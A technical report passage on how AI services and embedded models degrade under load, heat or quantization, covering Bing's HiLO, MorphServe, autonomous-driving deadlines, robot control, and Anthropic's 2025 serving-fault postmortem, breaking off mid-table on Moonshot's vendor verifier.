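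Engineers first run a new state on test traffic or a copy of real traffic, so no user sees the results. They then apply it to 0.5% of users for one to three days, and later to 1% and 5%, while comparing revenue and usage with normal service. They also test the whole system at the planned peak load to check whether the state saves as much as expected. The process often takes weeks or months. One service with more than 90,000 small tasks needed three months of analysis.

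These are the levels for one of Bing's expensive ranking models:

| State | Fewer calls to the model | Less time per call | Loss of relevance, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3% | no change | under 0.1 |
| L2 | 7% | no change | under 0.1 |
| L3 | 13% | no change | under 0.1 |
| L4 | 22% | 7% | 0.1 to 0.25 |
| L5 | 29% | 12% | 0.1 to 0.25 |

Each call takes less time because the model runs with fewer layers, a method Microsoft had validated but not yet put into production. If compute per call falls in proportion to time, L5 reduces the model's total work by 1 − 0.71 × 0.88 = 38%, compared with 29% from fewer calls alone. Skipping the model lowers relevance by far more than 0.5 points.

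HiLO degrades Copilot Search, Bing's conversational search, differently. As load rises, it moves the Copilot Search tab further to the right, then turns off suggestions and other features that trigger model calls, and finally hides the tab. This reduces how many people reach the language model without changing which model they get. The evidence from HiLO therefore concerns the ranking of search results much more than the quality of generated answers.

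### What happened in January 2026

Nine traffic surges crossed the overload threshold that month, lasting from about 10 minutes to 3 hours and peaking at 1.02 to 2.38 times the data centre's usual peak. HiLO handled all nine, and every data centre stayed above 99.95% availability. The worst drop in relevance was 0.425 points, in the largest surge. Each time, the product was degraded for less time than the surge lasted, because HiLO responds to the load on the services rather than to traffic volume.

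Services can also be overloaded at ordinary traffic. In one Asia-Pacific data centre, a model ran short of capacity for about six hours a day on two days, with traffic at 94% of the usual peak. Relevance fell by 0.14 points, compared with 1.11 in the earlier incident. The two events differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Capacity tests allow a fairer comparison. Engineers pushed two data centres to about twice their usual peak with and without HiLO, and more searches failed to return any results without it.

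The relevance score missed some of the ways results got worse for users. Risvik and colleagues report that a measure of how often Bing showed very recent content fell by about 11% in L1 and by 14 to 15% in L2, the two mildest degraded states. Microsoft tracked freshness separately, so its engineers knew about this drop. Users also reworded their searches up to 3.5% more often, a sign that they hadn't found what they wanted. The published results don't cover safety, such as whether harmful pages appeared more often.

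### Changing precision in the middle of an answer

Outsiders can't easily tell how often chatbot companies lower quality when traffic rises. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (Sanabria, 2026), a theoretical study of congested AI services, describes it as a common response. Users accused Anthropic of doing this in April 2026, and some of its competitors joined in the accusation, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic denied it. Researchers have published a detailed design for lowering language models' quality under load.

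Su, Lan and colleagues built and tested MorphServe (*Efficient and Workload-Aware LLM Serving*, 2025), a system that replaces some of a model's layers with quantized copies while the model is generating text. The operator sets the triggers, for instance when the KV cache is more than 85% full or requests wait longer than 100 milliseconds. The computer's main memory holds all versions of each layer. In Llama 2 7B, a 16-bit layer takes up 0.4 gigabytes and a 4-bit layer takes up 0.1. Copying in a 4-bit layer and preparing it takes about 6 milliseconds, during which the chip keeps generating text. When demand falls, MorphServe restores the 16-bit layers.

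Swapping eight layers frees 2.4 gigabytes of memory. This model's KV cache needs about 0.5 megabytes per token, so the freed memory can hold about six more requests of the length used in the tests (512 tokens in and 256 out). Those requests no longer have to wait for others to finish.

Su and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 72-second extracts from real traffic records. They measured the time within which 95% of requests got their first token. MorphServe made this time 2.2 to 3.9 times shorter than with the 16-bit model in a cautious setting, and 3.4 to 19.5 times shorter in an aggressive one. Quality scores fell by at most 2.2% in the cautious setting, compared with 2.3 to 9.5% when the 4-bit model ran all the time.

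These scores measure overlap with a reference text, and that kind of measure failed to show lost refusals in Kadadekar's tests of small quantized models. Su and colleagues did not test refusals or any other safety behaviour. They chose the order in which to swap layers by measuring the effect on encyclopedia text, so a layer that matters for refusing harmful requests could be among the first swapped. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the published results don't rule it out.

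Quality need not fall if another chip has spare memory. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unlock the Potential of Fine-grained LLM Serving via Dynamic Module Scaling*, relieved an overloaded chip by moving one layer of a 13-billion-parameter model to another chip. At 50 to 55 requests a second, this cut the response time from as much as 37 seconds to about 11. Bing also spreads traffic across data centres before it lowers quality. Operators should try options like these first, but they stop working when every chip is busy.

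### Failures seen in operation

In a documented incident before HiLO, Bing fell into a combination of states that nobody had tested. HiLO makes this much less likely. But as a precaution, each service applies either the level HiLO assigns or the level it would set on its own, whichever is stricter, so one service under unusual pressure can still put the product in an untested combination.

A service can also oscillate, switching repeatedly between normal and degraded modes. This happened when Microsoft took a large US data centre offline for more than 30 hours of maintenance and two others took over its traffic. One of them had too little capacity for a GPU-heavy model, so HiLO degraded the product. Load fell, HiLO restored normal service, and load rose again. This cycle repeated for hours until engineers added capacity for the model. Relevance never dropped by more than 0.38 points, but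 two people making the same search a few minutes apart could get different results.

HiLO has a damping setting that slows recovery, and a higher value would have reduced the switching. Bing's operators keep it low because staying degraded for longer loses more revenue than trying to recover too early. That may be reasonable for a search engine, but it is a poor choice for an AI agent in the middle of a long task, because the agent's model might change several times between steps.

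Two control loops can also interfere with each other. In one event, traffic spiked twice, apparently because the system that moves traffic between data centres and the system that lowers quality were both reacting to the same load signal.

A degraded mode that works well can hide a capacity shortage. For more than two weeks, several Bing data centres ran in degraded mode every day because one model had too little capacity. The problem looked minor because relevance and error rates stayed within their limits and each episode ended quickly. Microsoft now tracks how often, how deeply and for how long its products are degraded, and treats unusually long or deep degradation caused by a model as a serious incident.

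### Failures that follow from the design

The failures in this part come from a mathematical model or from reasoning about how these systems work, not from reported incidents.

**Retries.** Users who get a poor answer often ask again, which adds load. Sanabria gives an example in which the strong model takes 100 milliseconds per answer and the weak one 60. If 60% of the weak model's answers are unsatisfactory and 80% of those users ask again, the average time per task is

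60 / (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 115 milliseconds

The weak model therefore uses 15% more capacity than the strong one, and switching to it makes the queue grow faster. The service may also get stuck on the weak model after the surge ends. Suppose 20,000 new tasks then arrive each second. With the weak model, about 20,000 × 0.115 = 2,300 jobs are in the system at any time. If the service restores the strong model only when there are fewer than 2,200 jobs, it will never switch back, even though there would be only 2,000 with the strong model. The failure rates in this example are invented and very high. At Bing, the small rise in reworded searches suggests that retries add little load. Retries could matter more with coding agents, which try again automatically when a program fails.

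**Urgent demand.** Traffic often rises because something has happened. After an earthquake, many people ask at once whether to leave a building or how to shut off the gas. Suppose a service is degraded 2% of the time, has twice its normal traffic during those periods, and gets ten times the usual share of urgent questions. The degraded mode then answers

(0.02 × 2 × 10) / (0.02 × 2 × 10 + 0.98) = 29%

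of all urgent questions. The loss of fresh content at Bing suggests how this could do harm, because recent information matters most during an emergency.

The loss of quality can be considerable. *TRIAGE* (Basavaraj and Kumar, 2026) tested a router that chose between a small and a large model running on a single chip. When the router took load into account, it stopped using the large model entirely at all three traffic levels tested. Response times at the 95th percentile fell by 85 to 96%, and accuracy fell by about 7 points. An operator can limit the harm by exempting high-risk requests from the cuts, using the same risk check that decides which models may answer them.

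If a safety filter stops 90% of the harmful answers that the main model lets through, turning it off makes those answers ten times as common. Methods for choosing what to cut under heavy traffic can overlook this. Under the Brownout approach, a designer marks parts of the software as optional. A filter that reads each answer for dangerous content may look optional because the service works without it, and removing it frees compute and shortens the wait. Removing it would also score very well in the process Bing's teams use to choose cuts, which weighs saved load against lost relevance, because relevance wouldn't suffer.

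A filter can also stop checking some answers without anyone deciding to remove it. If a service gives its filter half a second to check each answer and sends the answer anyway when time runs out, more answers will go out unchecked as the filter becomes overloaded. The safer design reserves capacity for the checks and holds back any answer whose check hasn't finished. More users will then wait or see an error message during a surge, but they will know something is wrong.

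**Inputs that use a lot of compute.** Some requests make a model write or reason for far longer than their length suggests. Suppose a typical request takes 500 tokens and 1% of requests take 20,000. The average becomes

0.99 × 500 + 0.01 × 20,000 = 695 tokens

Total load rises by 39%, although the number of requests stays the same, so a limit on requests per minute won't prevent it. People may send such inputs innocently, but an attacker could also send them to push a service into its degraded mode, which would lower quality for everyone. If the model also refused fewer harmful requests in that mode, the attacker could exploit that. The operator can defend against this by limiting the compute each account uses, capping the length of each answer, and lowering quality first for the accounts that use the most compute.

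### An example with three states

Consider a chat service with the states below. The percentages give the compute for an average request, compared with normal service.

| State | What changes | Compute per request |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | nothing | 100% |
| Reduced | medium reasoning effort instead of high for low-risk requests | 75% |
| Minimum | a smaller model for low-risk requests | 50% |

In every state, high-risk requests get normal service and the safety checks stay on. The controller measures utilisation, the share of total capacity in use. If utilisation stays above 90% for two minutes, the service moves down one state.

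Moving back up needs a lower threshold, because each request will then use more compute. If the service is in Reduced at 80% utilisation and returns to Normal, utilisation would be 80 / 0.75 = 107%, and the controller would soon have to degrade again. To avoid this, the recovery threshold has to meet the condition

recovery threshold < 90% × (compute per request now / compute per request after the move)

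For the move from Reduced to Normal, this gives 90% × 0.75 = 67.5%, and for the move from Minimum to Reduced, 90% × 0.50 / 0.75 = 60%. The operator leaves some room for error and sets the thresholds at 60% and 55%. Utilisation also has to stay below them for 15 minutes, so recovery is much slower than degradation. An evening might go like this, with demand expressed as a share of what the service can handle in its normal state:

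| Time | Demand | State | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 80% | Normal | 80% |
| 18:10 | 110% | Normal | full, and a queue forms |
| 18:12 | 110% | Reduced | 83% |
| 18:30 | 140% | Reduced | full, and a queue forms |
| 18:32 | 140% | Minimum | 70% |
| 19:00 | 100% | Minimum | 50% |
| 19:15 | 100% | Reduced | 75% |
| 19:40 | 75% | Reduced | 56% |
| 19:55 | 75% | Normal | 75% |

The service changes state four times. With a recovery threshold of 85% and no waiting period, it would have returned to Normal almost as soon as it entered Reduced, then switched back and forth between the two until demand rose further. Because recovery is slower, users get reduced quality from 19:40 to 19:55, although the service could have handled them normally.

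Above 180% of normal capacity, even Minimum exceeds 90% utilisation, so the service has to queue or reject requests. Basavaraj and Kumar found in a simulation that a controller without this option kept missing its 10-second target because requests were already piling up in front of the small model. Clearly asking users to try again later is better than adding an untested fourth state that is even weaker.

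### Safety results for each state

A single safety score for the whole service can hide a drop in safety in the degraded states. Suppose the service above refuses 99% of harmful requests in Normal, 98% in Reduced and 90% in Minimum, and that these states handle 95%, 4% and 1% of harmful requests. The overall refusal rate is 98.9%, almost the same as in Normal, but in Minimum, during the worst part of a surge, the service gives harmful answers ten times as often as in Normal. Someone who notices the slowdown can send harmful requests while the service is in that state.

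The operator needs to compare each degraded state with normal service, using the same tests as for a quantized model and applying all of the state's cuts together. Testing only the most degraded state isn't enough, because a smaller saving can cause a bigger loss of safety. In Kadadekar's tests, the 4-bit GPTQ version of one small model lost far more of its refusals than a nominal 3-bit version did.

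The amount of testing then depends largely on the number of states. The earlier example for quantized models required 1,240 harmful requests per comparison. Two degraded states would need 2,480 answers, plus those from normal service, and the five degraded states in HiLO would need 6,200. A system like MorphServe that can swap from 1 to 32 layers has at least 32 degraded versions of one model, which would need 39,680 answers. An operator who wants to swap layers could allow only two or three specific numbers of swapped layers and test those.

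Some tests should include a change of state partway through, such as a conversation that one model starts and another finishes. Changes within a single answer are harder to test because they can come at any token. Ri and colleagues found that the signal of a coming refusal rises sharply as a model finishes reading the prompt, so precision may matter more at that moment than later. It is simpler to let every answer finish in the state it started in. This gives up part of MorphServe's advantage, but for answers of a few hundred tokens it delays the switch by only seconds.

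The results for a state also go out of date when the model changes. At Bing, new versions of models at first arrived faster than engineers could validate their degraded states, so Microsoft made this validation part of developing each model. A chat service should likewise test refusals in each state as part of model development, and block any state that hasn't passed for the current model. The controller can then skip to the next approved state, or queue requests if there is none.

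Finally, the operator should record the state with every answer, as Bing's services do for every page of results. Without that record, if a user reports a dangerous answer produced at lowered quality on Tuesday evening, engineers who repeat the question on Wednesday morning will be testing the normal state and may wrongly conclude that there is no problem.

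## Vehicles and robots that must act before a deadline

Someone who waits an extra second for a chatbot's answer can still use it. A car keeps moving while its software computes, so a late answer may no longer fit the situation. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), 100 milliseconds of added delay means that the car travels another 3 metres before it reacts. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, give the distance a car needs to stop as

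stopping distance = v² / (2a) + v × L

where v is the speed, a is the strongest braking the car can manage and L is the delay between sensing and acting. If a is 7 metres per second squared, roughly hard braking on a dry road, the braking itself takes 64.3 metres. Suppose the car would have stopped just short of a pedestrian. With 3 metres less to brake in, it hits the person at √(2 × 7 × 3) = 6.5 metres a second, or 23 km/h.

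Delay also makes steering less stable, because each correction responds to a position the car has already left. Weng and Yun tested a driving model in the CARLA driving simulator. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed at least 92% of its routes and collided in at most 25% of runs. At 200 milliseconds, it completed at most 8% of its routes and collided in 83 to 100% of runs. Each setting had only 12 runs. The model also issued commands less often at the longer delays, which may explain part of the drop.

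A faster model isn't always safer, because it may not detect obstacles as far away. In *D3*, Gog, Kalra and colleagues (2022) compared two object detectors on a real test vehicle. The accurate one detected a pedestrian 72 metres away, and the fast one only 40 metres away. At 7 metres a second, the car needed 7.66 metres to stop with the fast detector and 11.14 with the accurate one, so only the fast one would save a pedestrian who stepped out 10 metres ahead. At 17 metres a second, the car needed 43.43 metres to stop with the fast detector, which is more than its 40-metre range. The accurate detector's extra delay of about half a second would add about 8 metres, but the car could still stop within that detector's 72-metre range.

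### How heat and power limits slow a processor

The processor in a robot or car often sits in a small enclosure with little airflow. When it gets too hot, its control software lowers the clock speed and voltage. This thermal throttling reduces both the heat and the amount of computing. Many robots use NVIDIA's Jetson family of small computers. In an example from NVIDIA's *Jetson Orin Nano Series, Jetson Orin NX Series, and Jetson AGX Orin*, throttling starts when the graphics processor (GPU) reaches about 99 °C, and the system shuts down at 104.5 °C. A drop in voltage or too much current from the battery can also trigger a slowdown.

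Operators can also limit power deliberately. These are the settings for the 64-gigabyte Jetson AGX Orin, with the last column calculated from the clock speed and the number of active GPU units:

| Power mode | GPU clock | Active GPU units | Peak GPU arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1,301 MHz | 8 | 100% |
| 50 watts | 816 MHz | 8 | 63% |
| 30 watts (default) | 612 MHz | 4 | 24% |
| 15 watts | 408 MHz | 3 | 12% |

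If a developer measures speed in the unrestricted mode but ships the robot in the default mode, the robot will have only a quarter of the peak arithmetic throughput available in testing. How much this slows the model depends on what limited its speed. *Optimization of Layer Skipping and Frequency Scaling for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) reports that halving a Jetson Orin's GPU clock from 612 to 306 MHz doubled an image-recognition network's running time from 13 to 26.5 milliseconds. *DVFS-Aware DNN Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that on older Jetsons, changing the clock speed has less effect when it is already high, because the processor is often waiting for memory.

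A short test can miss thermal throttling because heat takes time to build up. In *ThermE*, Lu, Wang and Liu (2026) ran a language model with 8 billion parameters continuously on a Jetson AGX Orin in a chamber at 48 °C. The GPU clock held steady for 22 minutes, until the chip reached 98.6 °C, then dropped by 6.7%, and further cuts followed. Between 45 and 150 minutes, the time to first token was 2.43 times its reference level, while the time for each later token was only 1.11 times. This is consistent with prefill being limited by arithmetic and decode by memory. Models that process camera images also do much of their work in one large pass, so throttling may affect them more like prefill than decode.

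Cooling makes a large difference. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer) began throttling after 14 to 17 minutes and ended up about 24% slower, while a Jetson stayed below 65 °C. The Pi also stayed cool when the model ran on a separate AI accelerator.

A long slowdown can leave a robot blind. Roy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat*, simulated a robot in a sealed enclosure in desert heat, using this relation for the temperature at which the chip settles:

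chip temperature = air temperature + thermal resistance × power

In 45 °C air, a chip with a thermal resistance of 2 °C per watt running a 25-watt detector would reach 95 °C if it didn't throttle at 90 °C. A robot that always ran the largest detector went up to 12.5 seconds without an on-time detection, and up to 91 seconds when the air was at 55 °C. Switching to smaller detectors before the chip overheated kept the gaps below a second. The researchers chose harsh conditions, and they cite a real Jetson in an outdoor enclosure that ran a lighter detector without throttling.

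In these simulations, a simple rule that barred the largest detector above 88 °C worked nearly as well as forecasting the temperature. But on a chip with 20% more thermal resistance, the robot throttled for up to 29% of a mission under the same rule. Operators can also cap the clock in advance. For a Raspberry Pi 5 without a fan, which throttled 1,823 times in half an hour, *Sustainable Edge Vision via Empirically Calibrated DVFS* (2026) reports that a 25% lower clock reduced the frame rate by about 15% and power by about 26%, without changing the model's outputs. A steady, slightly lower speed makes it much easier to plan for deadlines than a speed that drops without warning. NVIDIA's *Thermal Management* (2026) states that the safety versions of the company's vehicle software don't support hardware-based thermal throttling. The car's cooling must therefore handle full load, because overheating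 leads to a shutdown.

### Algorithms that can stop at any time

An ordinary neural network has no answer until its last layer has run, so interrupting it at the deadline yields nothing. An anytime algorithm always has an answer ready, and the answer tends to improve the longer the algorithm runs. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term in 1988 in work on planning under time pressure. A path planner can work this way by quickly finding a safe path and then spending the remaining time looking for a smoother one. Early exit gives a neural network part of this ability.

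Shlomo Zilberstein, who developed the theory in the 1990s, distinguished interruptible algorithms, which software can stop without warning, from contract algorithms, which need to know their time limit at the start. Picking the largest detector that fits into 200 milliseconds is a contract. If the deadline moves to 150 milliseconds halfway through, the detector may have nothing to offer. For either kind, the developer first measures a performance profile, the expected quality of the result after each amount of time. The software should then keep computing as long as

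expected gain from more computing > expected cost of the extra delay

Here is an invented profile for a planner that has to avoid an obstacle:

| Planning time | Chance of a good plan | Gain from the last 50 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 90% | |
| 100 ms | 96% | 6 points |
| 150 ms | 98% | 2 points |
| 200 ms | 98.5% | 0.5 points |

If every 50 milliseconds of delay lowers the chance of avoiding the obstacle by 1 percentage point, the planner should stop computing at 150 milliseconds. If the obstacle is closer and the same delay lowers the chance by 3 points, it should stop at 100. The planner can look only one step ahead in this example because each gain is smaller than the last. If an algorithm improves in jumps, it may be worth running it through a step that gains nothing to reach a later jump. In practice, the effect of delay is hard to determine because it changes from moment to moment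 with the traffic.

### Driving systems with changing deadlines

D3's policy uses the car's speed and the predicted paths of other road users to set a deadline for the whole chain from camera to steering, then divides the time among the components. The detection component picks the slowest, most accurate model that fits its share. The planner is an anytime algorithm, so it keeps improving its plan until its share runs out. If a component misses its deadline, a handler starts within about 0.1 milliseconds and passes on a partial or earlier result so that the rest of the chain isn't delayed. After repeated misses, the policy can make the car brake or pull over.

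Gog and colleagues tested fixed and changing deadlines in two simulated emergencies. In one, a person steps out from behind a truck. In the other, the car comes up on a traffic jam with a partly hidden motorcycle. These are the speeds at impact in metres a second, where 0 means no collision:

| Deadline | Person, car at 12 m/s | Traffic jam, car at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 125 ms | 5.2 | 9.5 |
| 200 ms | 0 | 7.7 |
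| 250 ms | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| 400 ms | 6.6 | 0 |
| 500 ms | 6.9 | 0 |
| Changing (D3) | 0 | 0 |

No fixed deadline avoided both collisions. The shortest one failed to avoid even the pedestrian, because its detector did not recognise the person until they were 12 metres away. At 13 metres a second, D3 hit the pedestrian, as did every other setting.

Over a simulated drive of 50 kilometres, the car had 78 collisions when its components ran at fixed intervals based on worst-case times, and 25 with D3, a reduction of 68%. Most of that improvement came from dropping the worst-case schedule. When each component ran as soon as its inputs arrived, with no deadlines enforced, the best configuration had 36 collisions, and enforcing the best fixed deadline lowered that only to 34. D3, which changes the deadline, had 9 fewer, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about 30% of the time if the collisions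 were independent. The test was also hard enough to cause dozens of collisions in 50 kilometres, so the counts are a poor guide to ordinary driving.

D3 needs several detectors in memory, which small computers may not have room for. Weng and Yun instead trained one network to accept images at two sizes. At three quarters of full resolution, the car kept to its lane about as well but ran more red lights, because traffic lights are small. Switching to full resolution within 5 metres of a light reduced red-light violations from 42 to 15, with no collisions. The simulator gave the network the lights' positions. A real car could get these from a map, but a map doesn't show hazards such as a child about to run into the road.

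### Quantized robot control

Many new robots run a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. These models have billions of parameters, so developers quantize them to fit on the robot. Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026), in *LoopQ*, tested four such models in more than 180,000 simulated attempts at tasks. They kept the model, the quantized layers and the software the same and changed only the quantization method. The standard test, LIBERO, consists of household-style tasks for a robot arm. A harder version, LIBERO-plus, changes things like the camera angle, the lighting or the wording of the instruction. These are some of the changes in success rate, in percentage points:

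| Model and method | Standard test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, plain rounding, 4 bits | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| GR00T N1.5, QuantVLA, 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| UniVLA, AWQ, 4 bits | −0.7 | −4.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, ActQuant, 4 bits | −1.3 | −4.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, ActQuant, 3 bits | −1.7 | −8.4 |

The losses from 4-bit precision are hard to see on the standard test. This is probably because small errors change close decisions, as explained earlier for refusals, and the standard tasks contain few such decisions. QuantVLA and ActQuant were designed for robots, but plain 4-bit rounding did better on the models where Bukhari and colleagues compared the three methods.

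Quantizing a model to meet a deadline can slow it down. Storing π0.5 in 4 bits cut its peak memory from about 7 gigabytes to between 3 and 3.5. But on the Jetson AGX Thor, a computer built for robots, every 4-bit version tested ran 13 to 93% slower than the 16-bit one. Among data-centre chips, only the L4 ran the model faster, by at most 14%. π0.5 reads its images and instruction in a single pass whose speed is limited by arithmetic, and the chip has to do extra work to use the 4-bit weights. The part that generates movements takes 63% of the GPU's time and stayed at 16 bits. Even if the quantized layers had taken no time, the model would have run only 1.09 times as fast. Compiling the model without reducing its precision made it 3.8 times as fast.

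Other software can do better. *DyQ-VLA* (2026) reports that a robot finished physical tasks 1.59 times as fast when its model changed precision during the task as when it used the 16-bit model. It succeeded in 44 of 60 trials, compared with 45 for the 16-bit model. Sixty trials are too few to rule out a drop of 10 or even 15 percentage points in the success rate.

Rounding activations is riskier than rounding weights. In *VLAQuantBench* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), OpenVLA-OFT's success on one set of tasks fell from 97.5% to 2.5% with 8-bit weights and activations, though 8-bit weights alone did no harm. Keeping a single small output layer at its original precision brought success back to near normal. Bukhari and colleagues also found that the error in individual movements didn't predict whether the robot would finish its task, so developers have to test whole tasks. LIBERO's simulated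 world waits for the robot's next movement, so its success rates don't show the effect of slow responses. Success rates also don't distinguish between a robot that stops short of a cup and one that knocks it off the table.

### A simple controller as a backup

Since no test can show that a large neural network will always respond well and on time, engineers can add a second controller that is simple enough to verify. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine, and a small decision module checks each of its commands. The simple controller takes over if a command is late or would take the machine to a state from which the simple controller could no longer keep it safe.

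For a car, the simple controller might only brake in its lane. The decision module then has to switch while there is still room to stop:

switch if clear distance < v² / (2a) + v × (time between checks + time for the brakes to act)

At 30 metres a second, with a check every 0.1 seconds and brakes that take 0.2 seconds to act, a car travels up to 9 metres before it starts braking and another 64.3 metres before it stops, so the threshold is 73.3 metres. If a stationary obstacle is farther away than that, the car can still stop in time whatever the complex controller does, even if it misses a deadline.

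The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are correct. On a wet road with braking of 4 metres per second squared, the threshold is 121.5 metres, so a module set for dry roads would switch far too late. The module also needs to measure the clear distance, and if it uses the same detector as the complex controller and that detector misses a pedestrian, neither controller will brake. A separate sensor such as radar reduces this risk. The backup must also have its own processor, or guaranteed time on a shared one, since an overheated chip would slow both controllers. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists requirements for a practical timing model, including detecting a missed deadline before it happens and guaranteeing that the emergency manoeuvre then runs.

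Stopping can itself be dangerous. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a railway crossing or in a smoke-filled tunnel puts its passengers at risk. A drone can't stop its motors in the air, and a walking robot may fall if it stops mid-step. Pulling over can go wrong too. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. Designers therefore need a backup for each situation, and each backup makes the simple controller harder to verify.

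When a vehicle's computer takes longer to respond, slowing the vehicle down is often better than stopping it. If a hot chip raises the delay from 100 to 250 milliseconds, a car on a dry road can keep the same stopping distance by driving at 29 metres a second instead of 30. This small reduction in speed doesn't restore stable steering, which began to fail at a delay of about 150 milliseconds in Weng and Yun's simulations.

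### Testing for the worst case

The test should use the final device in its real enclosure, with all its other software running, at the highest air temperature it is rated for and in the lowest power mode it can enter. It should include crowded scenes, because tracking more people takes longer. The device should run until its temperature levels off and then for at least another hour. A ten-minute test would have missed the throttling on the Jetson at 48 °C and on the Raspberry Pi.

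Average response time doesn't show how late the slowest answers are, and those are the ones most likely to miss a deadline. In data from Baidu's Apollo driving system, Gog and colleagues found that the slowest 1% of perception results took at least 3.3 times the mean. At ten results a second, a result that slow comes about every ten seconds. The median can also improve while the slow cases get worse. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) describes software that skips the driving model on about 71% of steps. With one model, the median delay fell from 171 to 107 milliseconds, but the mean rose from 139 to 155 because some steps took much longer.

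Developers should log every response time along with the clock speed and temperature, and report the share of missed deadlines, the longest delay and the longest run of consecutive misses. If a robot that produces ten results a second misses 1% of its deadlines over 20 minutes, those 120 misses could be isolated delays of a tenth of a second or a single gap of 12 seconds.

If missed deadlines are independent, a one-hour test without any is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to three an hour. The longest delay in a test is also not necessarily the longest possible. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* notes that modern hardware often produces a long tail of rare, slow runs, which makes it hard to guarantee that every deadline is met.

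The next step is to replay the recorded delays in a simulator that keeps the world moving while the model computes, and to compare collisions and near misses with those of the original model. Finally, the developer should make the main model hang while the device is hot and at low power, and measure how long the backup takes to brake. The switching threshold should use that time instead of one measured on a cool device on a workbench.

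## Detecting an unannounced downgrade

The tests described so far require the tester to know which version of the model is answering. Customers of an online service usually don't know. Sometimes the operator doesn't either, because a fault in the serving software can weaken the model.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in feedback, but they became more frequent, and in late August the company opened an investigation. It found three separate faults, which it described that September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

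| Fault | Dates | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | from 5 August, with a fix from 4 September | Sonnet 4 | worse answers |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code |
| Faulty choice of tokens | late August to 4 September, or 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | the most probable token sometimes went missing |

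The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers configured for an upcoming version with a million-token context window. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent many more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first one, so some users got a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code had at least one misrouted message. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

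The second fault came from a misconfiguration on Google's TPU chips, one of three kinds of chip that run Claude. A speed optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. For example, an answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle.

The third fault came from a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude calculates the probability of each possible next token in 16-bit numbers, and the service then picks at random among the most probable ones. The compiler, which translates Anthropic's code for the TPUs, converted some of these steps to 32 bits because the chips handle them faster that way. Two parts of the calculation could then give different results for which token was most probable. In a simplified example, two tokens have probabilities of 0.401 and 0.400, and the 16-bit format, BF16, stores both as about 0.4004. If one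 step finds the highest probability at 32 bits, 0.401, and the next keeps only tokens whose 16-bit value is at least that high, the best token is dropped because its stored value is only 0.4004.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, it rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround. This exposed a different bug in the shortcut that finds the most probable tokens. The shortcut is faster than an exact search and should miss only unlikely tokens, but for certain batch sizes it returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic switched to the exact search and moved more of the calculation to 32 bits, which was slightly less efficient.

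The company wrote, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load," and nothing in its account contradicts this. But the second and third faults both arose in code meant to make the service faster, so a company can keep such a promise and still lower quality by accident while saving compute. It is also debatable whether the promise covers default settings, such as the reasoning effort that Anthropic lowered in spring 2026.

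### Why Anthropic's tests missed them

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases it to a small group first. The benchmarks didn't show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a stray character mid-solution may leave the final answer correct. The results were also noisy enough to hide a small loss of quality. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported, so they had few failed examples to study. Each fault caused different symptoms on different chips, and together the symptoms looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's change in traffic.

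InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a software engineer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. His criticism fits the third fault well. A test comparing the shortcut's results with those of an exact search could have found the bug without a benchmark, if it had covered the affected batch sizes. A unit test would have been less useful against misrouting, because every server may have worked as configured.

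Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service. It also added a test for unexpected characters. The postmortem gives no refusal rates for the affected weeks, so it is unclear whether the faults changed Claude's safety behaviour as well as its quality.

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

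Anyone with enough chips can download an open model and sell access to it, so customers can often choose among a dozen companies that offer the same model in name. After complaints about how Kimi K2 used tools on other companies' services, Moonshot published a test that compares them with its own, described in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*. It replaced this with a broader version when it released Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six checks:

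| Check | What it does | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | confirms that the service enforces the required settings, such as temperature | wrong settings, before any other test runs |
| OCRBench | has the model read text in images, in about five minutes | a broken image pipeline |
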